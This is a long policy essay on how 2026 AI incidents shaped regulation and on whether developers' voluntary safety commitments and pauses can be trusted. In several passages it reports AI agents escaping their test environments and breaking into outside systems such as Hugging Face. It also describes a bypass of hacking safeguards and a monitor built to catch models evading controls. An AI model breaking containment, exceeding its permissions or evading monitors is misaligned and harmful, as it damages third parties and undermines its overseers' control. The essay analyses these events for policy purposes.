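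The rates in the two studies, about one run in 23,500 for Anthropic and one in 12 for AISI, can't be compared directly because AISI had deliberately connected its agents to the internet, while Anthropic believed its agents were sealed off. AISI had also misconfigured some tasks, which made them look impossible to solve within the rules and probably encouraged the agents to look elsewhere. It said it couldn't yet tell how likely such behaviour was outside testing. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler similarly said that two company disclosures in nine days showed the risk was no longer hypothetical but didn't establish an industry pattern.

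These accounts all come from organisations describing their own mistakes, so they are probably reliable about embarrassing facts but less reliable about how often such incidents happen elsewhere. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations whose systems its models had entered. Neither had noticed, so those two intrusions would probably have stayed unknown if Anthropic hadn't looked.

### What the reporting rules required

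California and the European Union already had rules that required AI developers to report serious incidents. Two bills in Congress would create a federal reporting duty.

| Rule | Status | What a developer has to report | Did it cover the Hugging Face break-in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Certain incidents that kill or injure people, harm from a catastrophe, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe | Probably not |
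| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Duties since August 2025, fines possible from August 2026 | Serious incidents, which under the code include serious cybersecurity breaches | Arguably |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill of 23 July 2026 | Ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage, or certain kinds of evasion, but only outside structured testing | Probably not |
| FRONTIER Act | Draft text of 22 July 2026 | Critical safety incidents, including loss of control, even without harm | Probably |

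SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, is separate from the chatbot law and is aimed at disasters. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. The law's clause on deception comes closest to covering that incident, because the models did get around their developer's controls, but OpenAI's account doesn't describe them deceiving the company. Developers must report a qualifying incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

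The European position is less clear. OpenAI has signed the code of practice, which gives companies five days to send the European Commission a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. But the Act mainly concerns models that a company puts on the European market, and one of the models at Hugging Face was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. OpenAI's post mentions telling the affected services and the maker of the faulty software, but doesn't mention a report to any regulator.

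The Kill Switch Act might not require companies to report incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face, which its sponsors named as an example of the danger. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill two days after OpenAI's announcement. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that it requires reports only of events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the models were in a structured test when they broke in. A lawyer could argue that the test ended when they left the test environment, but a company that didn't want to report would have a reasonable defence. The bill was probably written without the break-in in mind, since the draft is dated 13 July, before anyone outside the companies knew about it.

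The FRONTIER Act fits better. The text published by Rep. Trahan's office (2026) counts unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) as a critical safety incident. It also counts a developer's loss of control over a model, even if no one is hurt. A model that leaves its test environment and attacks another company would seem to meet that description.

### Why Congress didn't act

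Congress had no shortage of proposals. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had introduced a federal testing bill in 2025. Biometric Update reported that it would have the Department of Energy test any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train for risks such as loss of control and "scheming behavior". Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, set out a programme of AI bills on 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI came forward (Sen. Warner's office, *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda*, 2026). The timing was presumably a coincidence, since the agenda would have taken more than a day to write.

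By September, many proposals were competing with one another. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft under negotiation in the Senate that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Republican John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would provide for an emergency shutdown, and Bernie Sanders's Ban Superintelligence Act would ban AI that far outperforms people. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that senators expected none of these proposals to advance.

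Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the shutdown bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if a single senator objects, and the Senate blocked it (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). On 16 September Everett and Gold judged the window to legislate before the November elections "essentially shut" (*Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, 2026). On 29 September they reported that it was unclear whether the negotiators could even introduce a joint bill before the elections (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

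That same day, 29 September, Warner tried the shortcut with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, a bill on mandatory safety reviews. Cruz objected and the bill failed (Belmore 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Meanwhile, President Trump was hosting AI executives at the White House, where House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation (Roll Call 2026, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*).

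Neither attempt tested whether a majority would have voted for the bill. Senators often ask for unanimous consent when they know someone will object, because it puts the objector on record. The two failures do show that the majority's leaders didn't give the subject time on the floor, which is the usual way for a bill to fail.

In Kingdon's terms, Congress had a problem and plenty of policies but not the politics. Senator Cruz is the best example. He sponsored rules to protect children from chatbots but objected to safety reviews for the most powerful models, within a few months of one of those models attacking a company. Legislators find it hard to refuse parents who blame a chatbot for a death. Hugging Face, the company attacked in July, wasn't asking for a law. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said in OpenAI's announcement that Hugging Face was grateful for OpenAI's collaboration.

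Democrats won control of Congress in November and will take over in January 2027. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) describes plans that include independent testing of advanced models, clearer liability for harm, and protection from increases in electricity costs caused by data centers. Representative Lori Trahan is pursuing the testing and liability measures. In October, Zoe Lofgren, who hopes to chair the House science committee, and other senior Democrats wrote to five AI companies, asking them to describe their security and report cases in which their AI tools had done things the designers didn't intend.

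Trump has repeatedly rejected mandatory rules for AI, and Congress needs two thirds of both houses to override a veto. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, told Reuters that a crisis could build that much support, and that Democrats could also attach AI rules to bills Congress must pass every year. He thought the chance of legislation was "much higher than people anticipate". Analysts have an incentive to make forecasts like this, but his reasoning matches what happened to Kefauver's bill.

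### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven, a Palantir system that uses AI to help find and sort targets, helped the US military strike more than 1,000 of them in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in the town of Minab and killed about 120 children.

Accounts of AI's role in the strike differ. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) draws on press reports in which US officials blamed old intelligence, unheeded warnings, and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision on a strike and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in this one, according to The Next Web.

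Both accounts could be true. If a database still listed the building as a military site, the software may have worked as its makers intended and still passed on a fatal error. A person who has to approve hundreds of targets a day may also approve one without properly checking it. Only the military's records could establish how much time the officers had and what the system showed them, and the Pentagon hadn't published its findings by late November, so lawmakers who wanted a new rule had no official conclusion to base it on.

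Existing rules don't help much. A Pentagon directive updated in 2023 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but leaves open how much is appropriate. The EU's AI Act excludes military systems. California's SB 53 and the draft FRONTIER Act both exclude lawful federal government activity from the catastrophic risks they cover. Campaigners have sought an international treaty on autonomous weapons since 2013, but they have focused mostly on weapons that choose their own targets, which largely leaves out systems that recommend targets to an officer.

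### Why only one of them produced laws

| | Chatbot deaths | Hugging Face break-in | Minab strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | High, with conversations that newspapers could print | High among specialists, but little to picture | High, though AI's part in it was hidden |
| Identifiable victims | Named teenagers with grieving parents | Companies, and nobody hurt | About 120 children, in a country at war with the United States |
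| Clear blame | Parents blamed the companies, which disputed it | OpenAI admitted it | Disputed between people, data and software |
| A ready bill | Yes, in California before the second lawsuit | Several, which competed | None that clearly covered it |
| Organised advocates | Parents and child-safety groups | AI safety groups and some lawmakers, but not the victim | Arms-control groups with a different target |
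| Result | State laws from 2025 | No federal law so far | No published findings |

The most plausible explanation for which incidents changed the law is that voters could identify with the victims and someone had already written a modest remedy. Severity doesn't explain the pattern, since far more children were killed at Minab than any chatbot lawsuit alleges. Clear blame doesn't explain it either, since OpenAI accepted responsibility for the break-in and faced no new law, while the chatbot companies disputed their responsibility and faced several.

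Three cases with one success are too few to separate those two factors, and other differences matter too. State legislatures are smaller than Congress and a single party often controls them, so they can pass laws that would stall in Washington. During a 2025 fight over whether to stop states from regulating AI, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, told the Senate, "This body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology." According to the IAPP, she added that the states had done so. If only Congress could have responded to the chatbot deaths, they might have produced no law either.

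### An order without a disaster

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no quick way to tell which of its customers were American, so it switched both models off for everyone.

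The government didn't publish the order, so the best first-hand account comes from the company that received it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around the safeguards that stop people from using Fable 5 for hacking. It had reviewed a demonstration and considered the weakness minor, because the method found only simple, known flaws that other public models could also find. It objected to withdrawing a product used by "hundreds of millions of people" over one narrow weakness, and argued that the same standard would stop almost every new model.

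Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the problem sound small, and officials may have known things that they left out of the letter. According to Mayer Brown's legal analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order came after an American company told senior officials that researchers could bypass the safeguards and reach the model's full hacking abilities. Those abilities were real. Weeks later, Mythos 5 made most of the unsanctioned attacks that AISI recorded. But AISI had deliberately switched the safeguards off, so its tests don't show how easily a member of the public could bypass them.

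The legal basis was also weak in places. Commerce relied on a 2018 law on exports of sensitive technology, but in opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had treated remote use of software as something other than an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote use, which suggests that some members thought it lacked that power. Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, called the order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted that the public knew of the order mainly through Anthropic's description.

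Commerce relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June it let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and a department spokesman told Fortune (2026) that officials had protected security while keeping the country ahead in AI. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the department had eased the remaining controls, and the company restored Fable 5 worldwide (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The episode lasted 18 days.

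California also suspended Cruise without a new law, but it used a clear legal power and published its reasons, so people could see why Waymo was still on the road. People outside the government could not tell from the June order whether Anthropic's models were more dangerous than its rivals', which is probably why the order satisfied almost no one. In *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Sen. Warner's office, 2026), five Democratic senators complained of unpredictable oversight and unclear standards, not of excessive strictness.

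### The case for writing rules now

The June order is a reason to pass a statute. A government that believes a model is dangerous will act, and without a law designed for the purpose it will use whatever existing power it can. Anthropic, which had reason to resent the order, wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The official alternative in June was a voluntary scheme, created by an executive order signed ten days earlier. King & Spalding explain that companies may offer their models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release. Warner's Secure AI Act would make that access compulsory, but wouldn't require the government's approval for a release or force a company to fix what the tests found. The power Commerce used in June therefore went further than the one Warner's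 bill would grant.

A second argument is that nobody can learn from incidents that stay secret. Hugging Face noticed its intruder and the British institute noticed its agents, but the organisations that Anthropic contacted had noticed nothing. The public's knowledge of such cases currently depends heavily on whether companies choose to look for them and disclose them. There is a worrying precedent in nuclear power, where the operators of Three Mile Island could have learned from an earlier stuck valve in Ohio.

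Writing rules early also gives critics time to find the flaws in them. If Congress had passed the Kill Switch Act in the week after the Hugging Face break-in, its exemption for structured testing would have become law.

### The case against haste

The same example supports the other side. Lawmakers wrote the definitions in SB 53 and the Kill Switch Act carefully and before the event, but both sets of definitions probably failed to cover the first big incident, because lawmakers were imagining deaths and sabotage, not a model that cheats on a test. People who write rules early are guessing, and if they guess wrong, companies can follow the rules, report nothing, and truthfully tell the public that they have complied.

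Some of the proposals also depend on a limit that nobody yet knows how to define. Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research lasted partly because inspectors can check it by counting days. A ban on superintelligence would need a similarly clear test, and the obvious candidate, the amount of computation used in training, is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

Hasty federal rules could also remove rules that work. The Senate draft from September would have overridden state AI laws. Depending on its wording, it might also have replaced the laws that followed the chatbot deaths with a weak national standard. The industry's objections are more predictable. The House's bipartisan bill would require companies to report accidents to a federal centre and submit to outside audits, with penalties of $1 million per violation. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation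 bill* quotes a critic who fears for developers' trade secrets. That is a reason to protect the reports, as regulators do in other industries, but not much of a reason to drop the reporting requirement.

A more serious worry is that companies might search less thoroughly for incidents if they expect a fine for each one they find. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs because OpenAI had disclosed an incident, and it published what it found although no law clearly required it to. American aviation deals with this problem by letting pilots report mistakes to NASA in confidence, and the regulator generally waives the penalty if the mistake wasn't deliberate. An AI reporting law could similarly punish concealment heavily and honest reports lightly or not at all.

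These objections are much stronger against a ban or a broad licensing system than against a duty to report. A reporting rule imposes little burden if it proves unnecessary, and it produces the evidence Congress would need for a more ambitious law. It would also be useful after almost any incident, which was Wilbur Cohen's test for the 1962 drug law. The most important choice is what triggers a report. The trigger should cover a model that escapes its developer's control during testing, even if nobody is hurt, because all of the summer's break-ins happened during testing.

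## Whether developers' safety commitments can hold permission

Congress has not required anyone to test advanced AI, so Americans who want the technology checked mostly have to rely on its developers' promises. A *safety commitment* is a developer's public promise about how it will test, secure, release or pause its models. Four questions help to judge one:

- Is it specific enough for people to agree on whether the company has kept it?
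- Can anyone outside the company check?
- Does the company pay a penalty for breaking it?
- Did the company keep it when that became expensive?

A promise that has never required a sacrifice is weak evidence of a company's intentions, because a company that plans to break it later would behave the same way until then.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, made eight promises at the White House. These included having insiders and outsiders test models before release, protecting the weights of unreleased models from theft, helping people recognise AI-generated content, and publishing their models' limitations. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024. The promises set no deadline for most of this work and did not provide for a body to judge it.

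Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies against a detailed rubric. The average score was just over 50%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

The scores reflect only what companies had disclosed. A company with excellent security would score zero if it kept it secret, and companies have good reasons to say little about their security. So the scores don't prove that 11 companies neglected security, only that outsiders couldn't tell whether those companies had kept the promise.

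The Frontier AI Safety Commitments were more specific. Sixteen companies made them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each company promised that before the next summit, in February 2025, it would publish a *safety framework*, a written policy that ties levels of model capability to required safeguards. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep severe risks below limits it had set itself.

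Anyone could check whether a company had published a safety framework, and about a dozen of the 20 companies that made the Seoul commitments had done so by the spring of 2025. Other parts of the commitments were harder to enforce. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published safety information about it only weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its commitments. Google replied that it was meeting them, and nobody had the authority to decide who was right.

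### How the frameworks changed

The three leading American developers all revised their frameworks, and each made its strictest promise depend more on what its competitors do.

| Company | Earlier promise | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safety measures fell behind | 2026: no general promise to pause alone, since that could produce "a world that is less safe" |
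| OpenAI | 2023: stop developing a model whose risk stayed "critical" after safeguards | 2025: if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements" |
| Google | 2024: "put on hold further deployment or development", or add other protections, if safeguards weren't ready | 2025: some safeguards "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols" |

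OpenAI attached conditions to its exception. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, say publicly that it was adjusting its requirements, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

Anthropic's change in February 2026 drew the most attention because the promise to pause had been the best-known part of its policy. *Time* reported that Anthropic would now delay development only if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. In exchange, Anthropic promised regular public reports on the risks of its models, outside review of some of them, and a published plan for improving its safeguards. The new policy is easier to check than the old one but binds the company less.

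All three companies make roughly the same argument. If a careful developer stops and careless ones continue, the careless ones will build the most powerful models and the careful one will lose its influence over the industry. The argument is reasonable and may be right, but every company can make it at once, and then nobody has promised to stop. It is a better argument for a law that binds all the competitors than for trusting any one of them.

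The revisions also weaken the promises that remain. Singapore's contact-tracing promise failed because an existing law overrode it, but a developer can override its own framework by editing it. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the kinds of insider its security had to withstand, shortly before releasing a model that needed that level of security. However, it applied those stricter protections to the model without being certain that its policy required them, so it was not simply avoiding its own rules.

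### OpenAI's slowdown in August

OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards during development, and not only before release, once a model reaches the "critical" level. The company faced a test of this commitment in August 2026, when it announced that it "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities in an upcoming model called Astra and paused some work on it (Constantin, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, 7 August 2026).

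On 18 August OpenAI announced a wider slowdown. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives the evidence about Astra and the July break-in at Hugging Face as the reasons. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* notes that Astra had no part in the break-in.

OpenAI stopped *reinforcement learning*, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold for longer. It also paused research in which its most advanced models could run code or reach the internet, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026). Some of that research had resumed under tighter controls by the time of the announcement, but much of the work with Astra had not.

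OpenAI also introduced a monitoring system that checks a model's actions and available reasoning for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to get around safeguards. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. If staff can't rule out a breach within another 30 minutes, the activity has to stop. OpenAI said the system needs about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

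This was a real sacrifice, and the company made it under a rule it had written before it knew about Astra. That is the best evidence so far that a safety framework can change what a developer does. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the whole field needed shared standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). That commitment is nearly the opposite of the exception OpenAI wrote into its framework in 2025.

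OpenAI was also under other pressure to pause. On 10 August Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened action in the Senate if the leading companies didn't slow down, and TechSpot wonders how much this influenced OpenAI. Sanders had little chance of passing a bill, but the company had just admitted to an embarrassing break-in and had reason to look responsible. OpenAI plans to revise its framework again, and after the 2025 revision, outsiders will want to know whether the next version would still have required the August pause.

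### Telling a safety pause from a stalled project

A company could say it paused a training run for safety when the run was actually going badly. Some online commenters raised this possibility about OpenAI, according to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news site Yicai. They asked what evidence the public would see that the safeguards were ready, and worried that "paused for safety" could become a standard excuse for poor results.

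OpenAI had commercial reasons to want such an excuse. Yicai cites reports that its revenue rose 18% to $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, while its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Anthropic's revenue for the same quarter was over $11.5 billion, and some of OpenAI's investors were disappointed.

Still, several facts count against the theory that OpenAI was hiding a failure. Hugging Face had independently confirmed the break-in. Announcing that a model may be dangerously good at hacking invites scrutiny from regulators, so it would be an odd way to cover up a weak model. Altman also said that OpenAI expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones. GPT-6.2 Astra was on the market by November and was among the strongest models available, which doesn't suggest that the project had stalled.

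None of this was conclusive in August, when people had to decide whether to believe OpenAI. TechSpot points out that the company never said when the slowdown began or when it would return to its normal pace. Without those dates, outsiders could not compare the slowdown with the company's original schedule.

An outside inspector with no stake in the answer could settle the question fairly easily, but none existed in August. The inspector would need to see which training runs the company had scheduled, how well they were going when it stopped them, what its computers did in the meantime, and what conditions it had set for starting again. The company wouldn't have to publish any of this.

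A pause also does more for public trust if the company has announced in advance what would trigger it. Anyone can then check what happened against the trigger, as they could to some extent with Astra. If the company first gives its reason when it announces the pause, people have only its explanation to go on.

### Anthropic's delay in November

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause of this less checkable kind on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic would put off *pretraining* its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. The company would use the time to improve its security and its models' alignment, meaning how reliably they do what people intend. No incident had prompted the decision.

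Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making models more capable. Smaller-scale research continues.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5 to 7% of the delay's length. One likely reason the effect is so small is that a company can keep running experiments while a large training run waits.

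The estimate comes from a model of AI progress that nobody can test directly, and it omits any benefit to Anthropic from improving its security before the training run rather than during it. But it still suggests that a pause shouldn't be judged by its length, because a delay can be expensive for a company and do little to slow the technology, particularly if its competitors don't stop.

Anthropic made this decision nine months after dropping its general promise to pause. It may therefore have behaved more cautiously than its policy required, which is to its managers' credit. But the public can't infer from this what the company will do next year, under different managers or with a rival closer behind. A voluntary pause is evidence of good intentions, which matter a great deal to trust, but it doesn't constrain what the company does later. The research on trust after scandals suggests that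 people need both good intentions and constraints.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the term Trump had ordered federal agencies to use for AI that day. The company leaders were Elon Musk of xAI, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Microsoft and Amazon, which had both made the 2023 promises, did not sign.

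The companies agreed to four steps:

1. Set up internal controls that monitor what their models can do and how they behave, during training and after release. The controls should cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. Give an internal team the job of making sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. Bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the controls.
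4. Have an independent committee of the board of directors receive reports from all of these people and oversee the repairs.

The part of the accord about unintended access followed several disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI about models that had gained such access. CP24's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) notes that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form, or had promised to.

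The accord has no legal force. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other", because "if something goes wrong, their companies are at stake". This has some merit, since American nuclear operators do police one another through INPO. But those operators inspect each other's plants, and the accord's four steps don't give any signatory the right to inspect another.

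Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the text of the third step, under which the auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended". The company decides what its controls are intended to do, so an auditor could truthfully report that weak controls were working as designed. Certification under the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had a similar limit. None of the four steps requires a company to publish the auditor's findings.

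### The first deadlines

The accord originally had no dates. In October the administration set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. It began work with a 120-day clock and told the companies to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. On 3 December its members met the companies and agreed on a timetable, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

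| Date | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Hired an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Held a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance |

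The dates make the accord much more specific, since anyone will be able to ask on 1 January which companies have hired an auditor. But they cover only the start of the work, with no deadline for an auditor to finish. In the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies only "aim to" hold the board meeting by the end of January.

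Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that the "critical areas" the controls should cover are still undefined, and that companies face no clear penalty for missing a deadline. The task force will deal with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. That will make coordination easier, but it also gives the industry a collective voice in how the government interprets the promises.

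### Who chooses the auditor

Avani Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells assessments of this kind. Desai's *Fortune* article, *Schellman CEO* (2026), points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit a model developer, what independence means, or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor might agree to examine only a narrow part of the safeguards, or might have helped to design them. Two companies could both keep the promise with audits of very different quality. Desai wants auditors to disclose their business ties, explain their methods and submit to outside review of their own work. Schellman would benefit from rules that favour established firms, but that doesn't weaken the objection.

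Other industries have had trouble with auditors who are chosen and paid by the company they audit. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment there with 473 factories. Under the usual system, auditors tended to report emissions just under the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories they inspected cut their pollution.

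The American accounting profession learned a similar lesson when the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned more from advising Enron than from auditing it. Congress responded in 2002 by restricting the other services auditors can sell to their clients and creating a board to inspect auditors.

Under the accord, each company chooses and pays its own auditor. The Gujarat experiment suggests it would be a fairly cheap improvement to have someone else assign the auditors and pay them from a fund that every signatory pays into. But auditing AI is harder than measuring smoke. Evaluators still disagree about how to test for some dangerous abilities, so even an honest auditor could miss a great deal.

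A government body could check the auditors, and the United States has one with the right expertise, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which is part of the Commerce Department and tests advanced models. But PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence. The request doesn't show that anyone has changed a test result, but it gives people who distrust the president a reason to distrust CAISSI's finding when it clears a model. Confidence in federal regulation of AI already divides sharply by party.

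The government's other arrangement for checking models, the voluntary pre-release testing that Trump ordered in June, is partly secret. Earlier drafts of the order had 90 days of access instead of 30, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent to Trump by a coalition of advocacy groups in September, argues that the framework for these reviews "must be public". Officials can reasonably keep the details of hacking tests secret, but if they want the reviews to reassure anyone, they need to disclose whether a company took part and what the government does when it finds a problem.

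### Promises that became law

Defenders of voluntary commitments argue that good rules begin with them, because a company tries out a practice, others copy it, and legislators can then require something they know is feasible. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord tries to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety. The accord acknowledges that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time.

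California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which several had been doing voluntarily since 2023. The bill followed *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, in which Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended an approach of "trust but verify". They proposed more public disclosure, protection for whistleblowers and independent evaluation, and they expected greater transparency to help public trust.

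The European Union's AI Act sets legal duties for developers of the most capable models, and its code of practice describes one way to meet them. The code's safety chapter draws heavily on the companies' own frameworks. A company can decline to sign the code, but it must then show that it complies with the Act in some other way. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, although it signed the White House accord a year later.

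| Commitment | Specific | Outsiders can check | Penalty | Held when costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | Mostly not | Only what companies disclose | None | Little evidence on model security |
| Seoul, 2024 | On publishing a framework | Whether a framework exists | None | Several companies published late or not at all |
| Companies' own frameworks | Partly | Partly | None | OpenAI slowed down in 2026, but all three loosened their terms |
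| White House accord, 2026 | On dates for starting | Not yet | None | No test yet |
| SB 53 | On publishing and reporting | Yes, for what it makes public | Up to $1 million per violation | No known test |
| EU code of practice | In more detail | The European Commission can | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the Act | No known test |

The fines differ enormously in size. At its revenue for the second quarter of 2026, OpenAI takes in $1 million about every 20 minutes. Three per cent of a year's revenue at that rate would be about $800 million. A company might reasonably treat the Californian fine as a small expense, although breaking a law also brings lawsuits and bad publicity.

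Turning a promise into law can also preserve its weaknesses. SB 53 lets each developer write its own safety framework and then legally requires the developer to follow it. This gives lawyers a reason to recommend vague wording, which is harder to violate. A developer may also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic published a separate document to comply with SB 53 and kept its older policy voluntary, so the law didn't stop it from dropping that policy's promise to pause.

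The accord goes further than SB 53 in one respect, because its signatories have promised to hire outside evaluators. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it uses outside evaluators but not to hire any. The European code does expect independent evaluation of the riskiest models, with some exceptions. If the companies hire auditors by the end of December, it will be harder for them to argue later that a law requiring audits is impractical.

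### Promises that delay law

Critics think voluntary promises are mainly meant to prevent laws. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told the Associated Press that "the only way to reduce the risks" is through legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers. Some officials openly prefer promises. When the White House announced the accord, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the bargain as "police yourselves".

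Trump and the executives signed the accord on the day that a Senate bill on mandatory safety reviews failed, which fits the criticism. But the bill failed because one senator objected, and the Senate had already neglected several other bills, so the accord can't have been the main obstacle. The accord may do more harm in 2027, when Democrats take control of Congress, because opponents of their bills can say that the companies are already doing what is needed.

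Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) argue in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* that companies can head off regulation by improving just enough that campaigning for a law is no longer worth their opponents' trouble. They found that American companies cut toxic emissions more where membership of conservation groups was growing, and they treat that growth as a sign that regulation was becoming more likely. In their model, these voluntary improvements can leave everyone better off, because the public gets cleaner air without the expense of a political fight.

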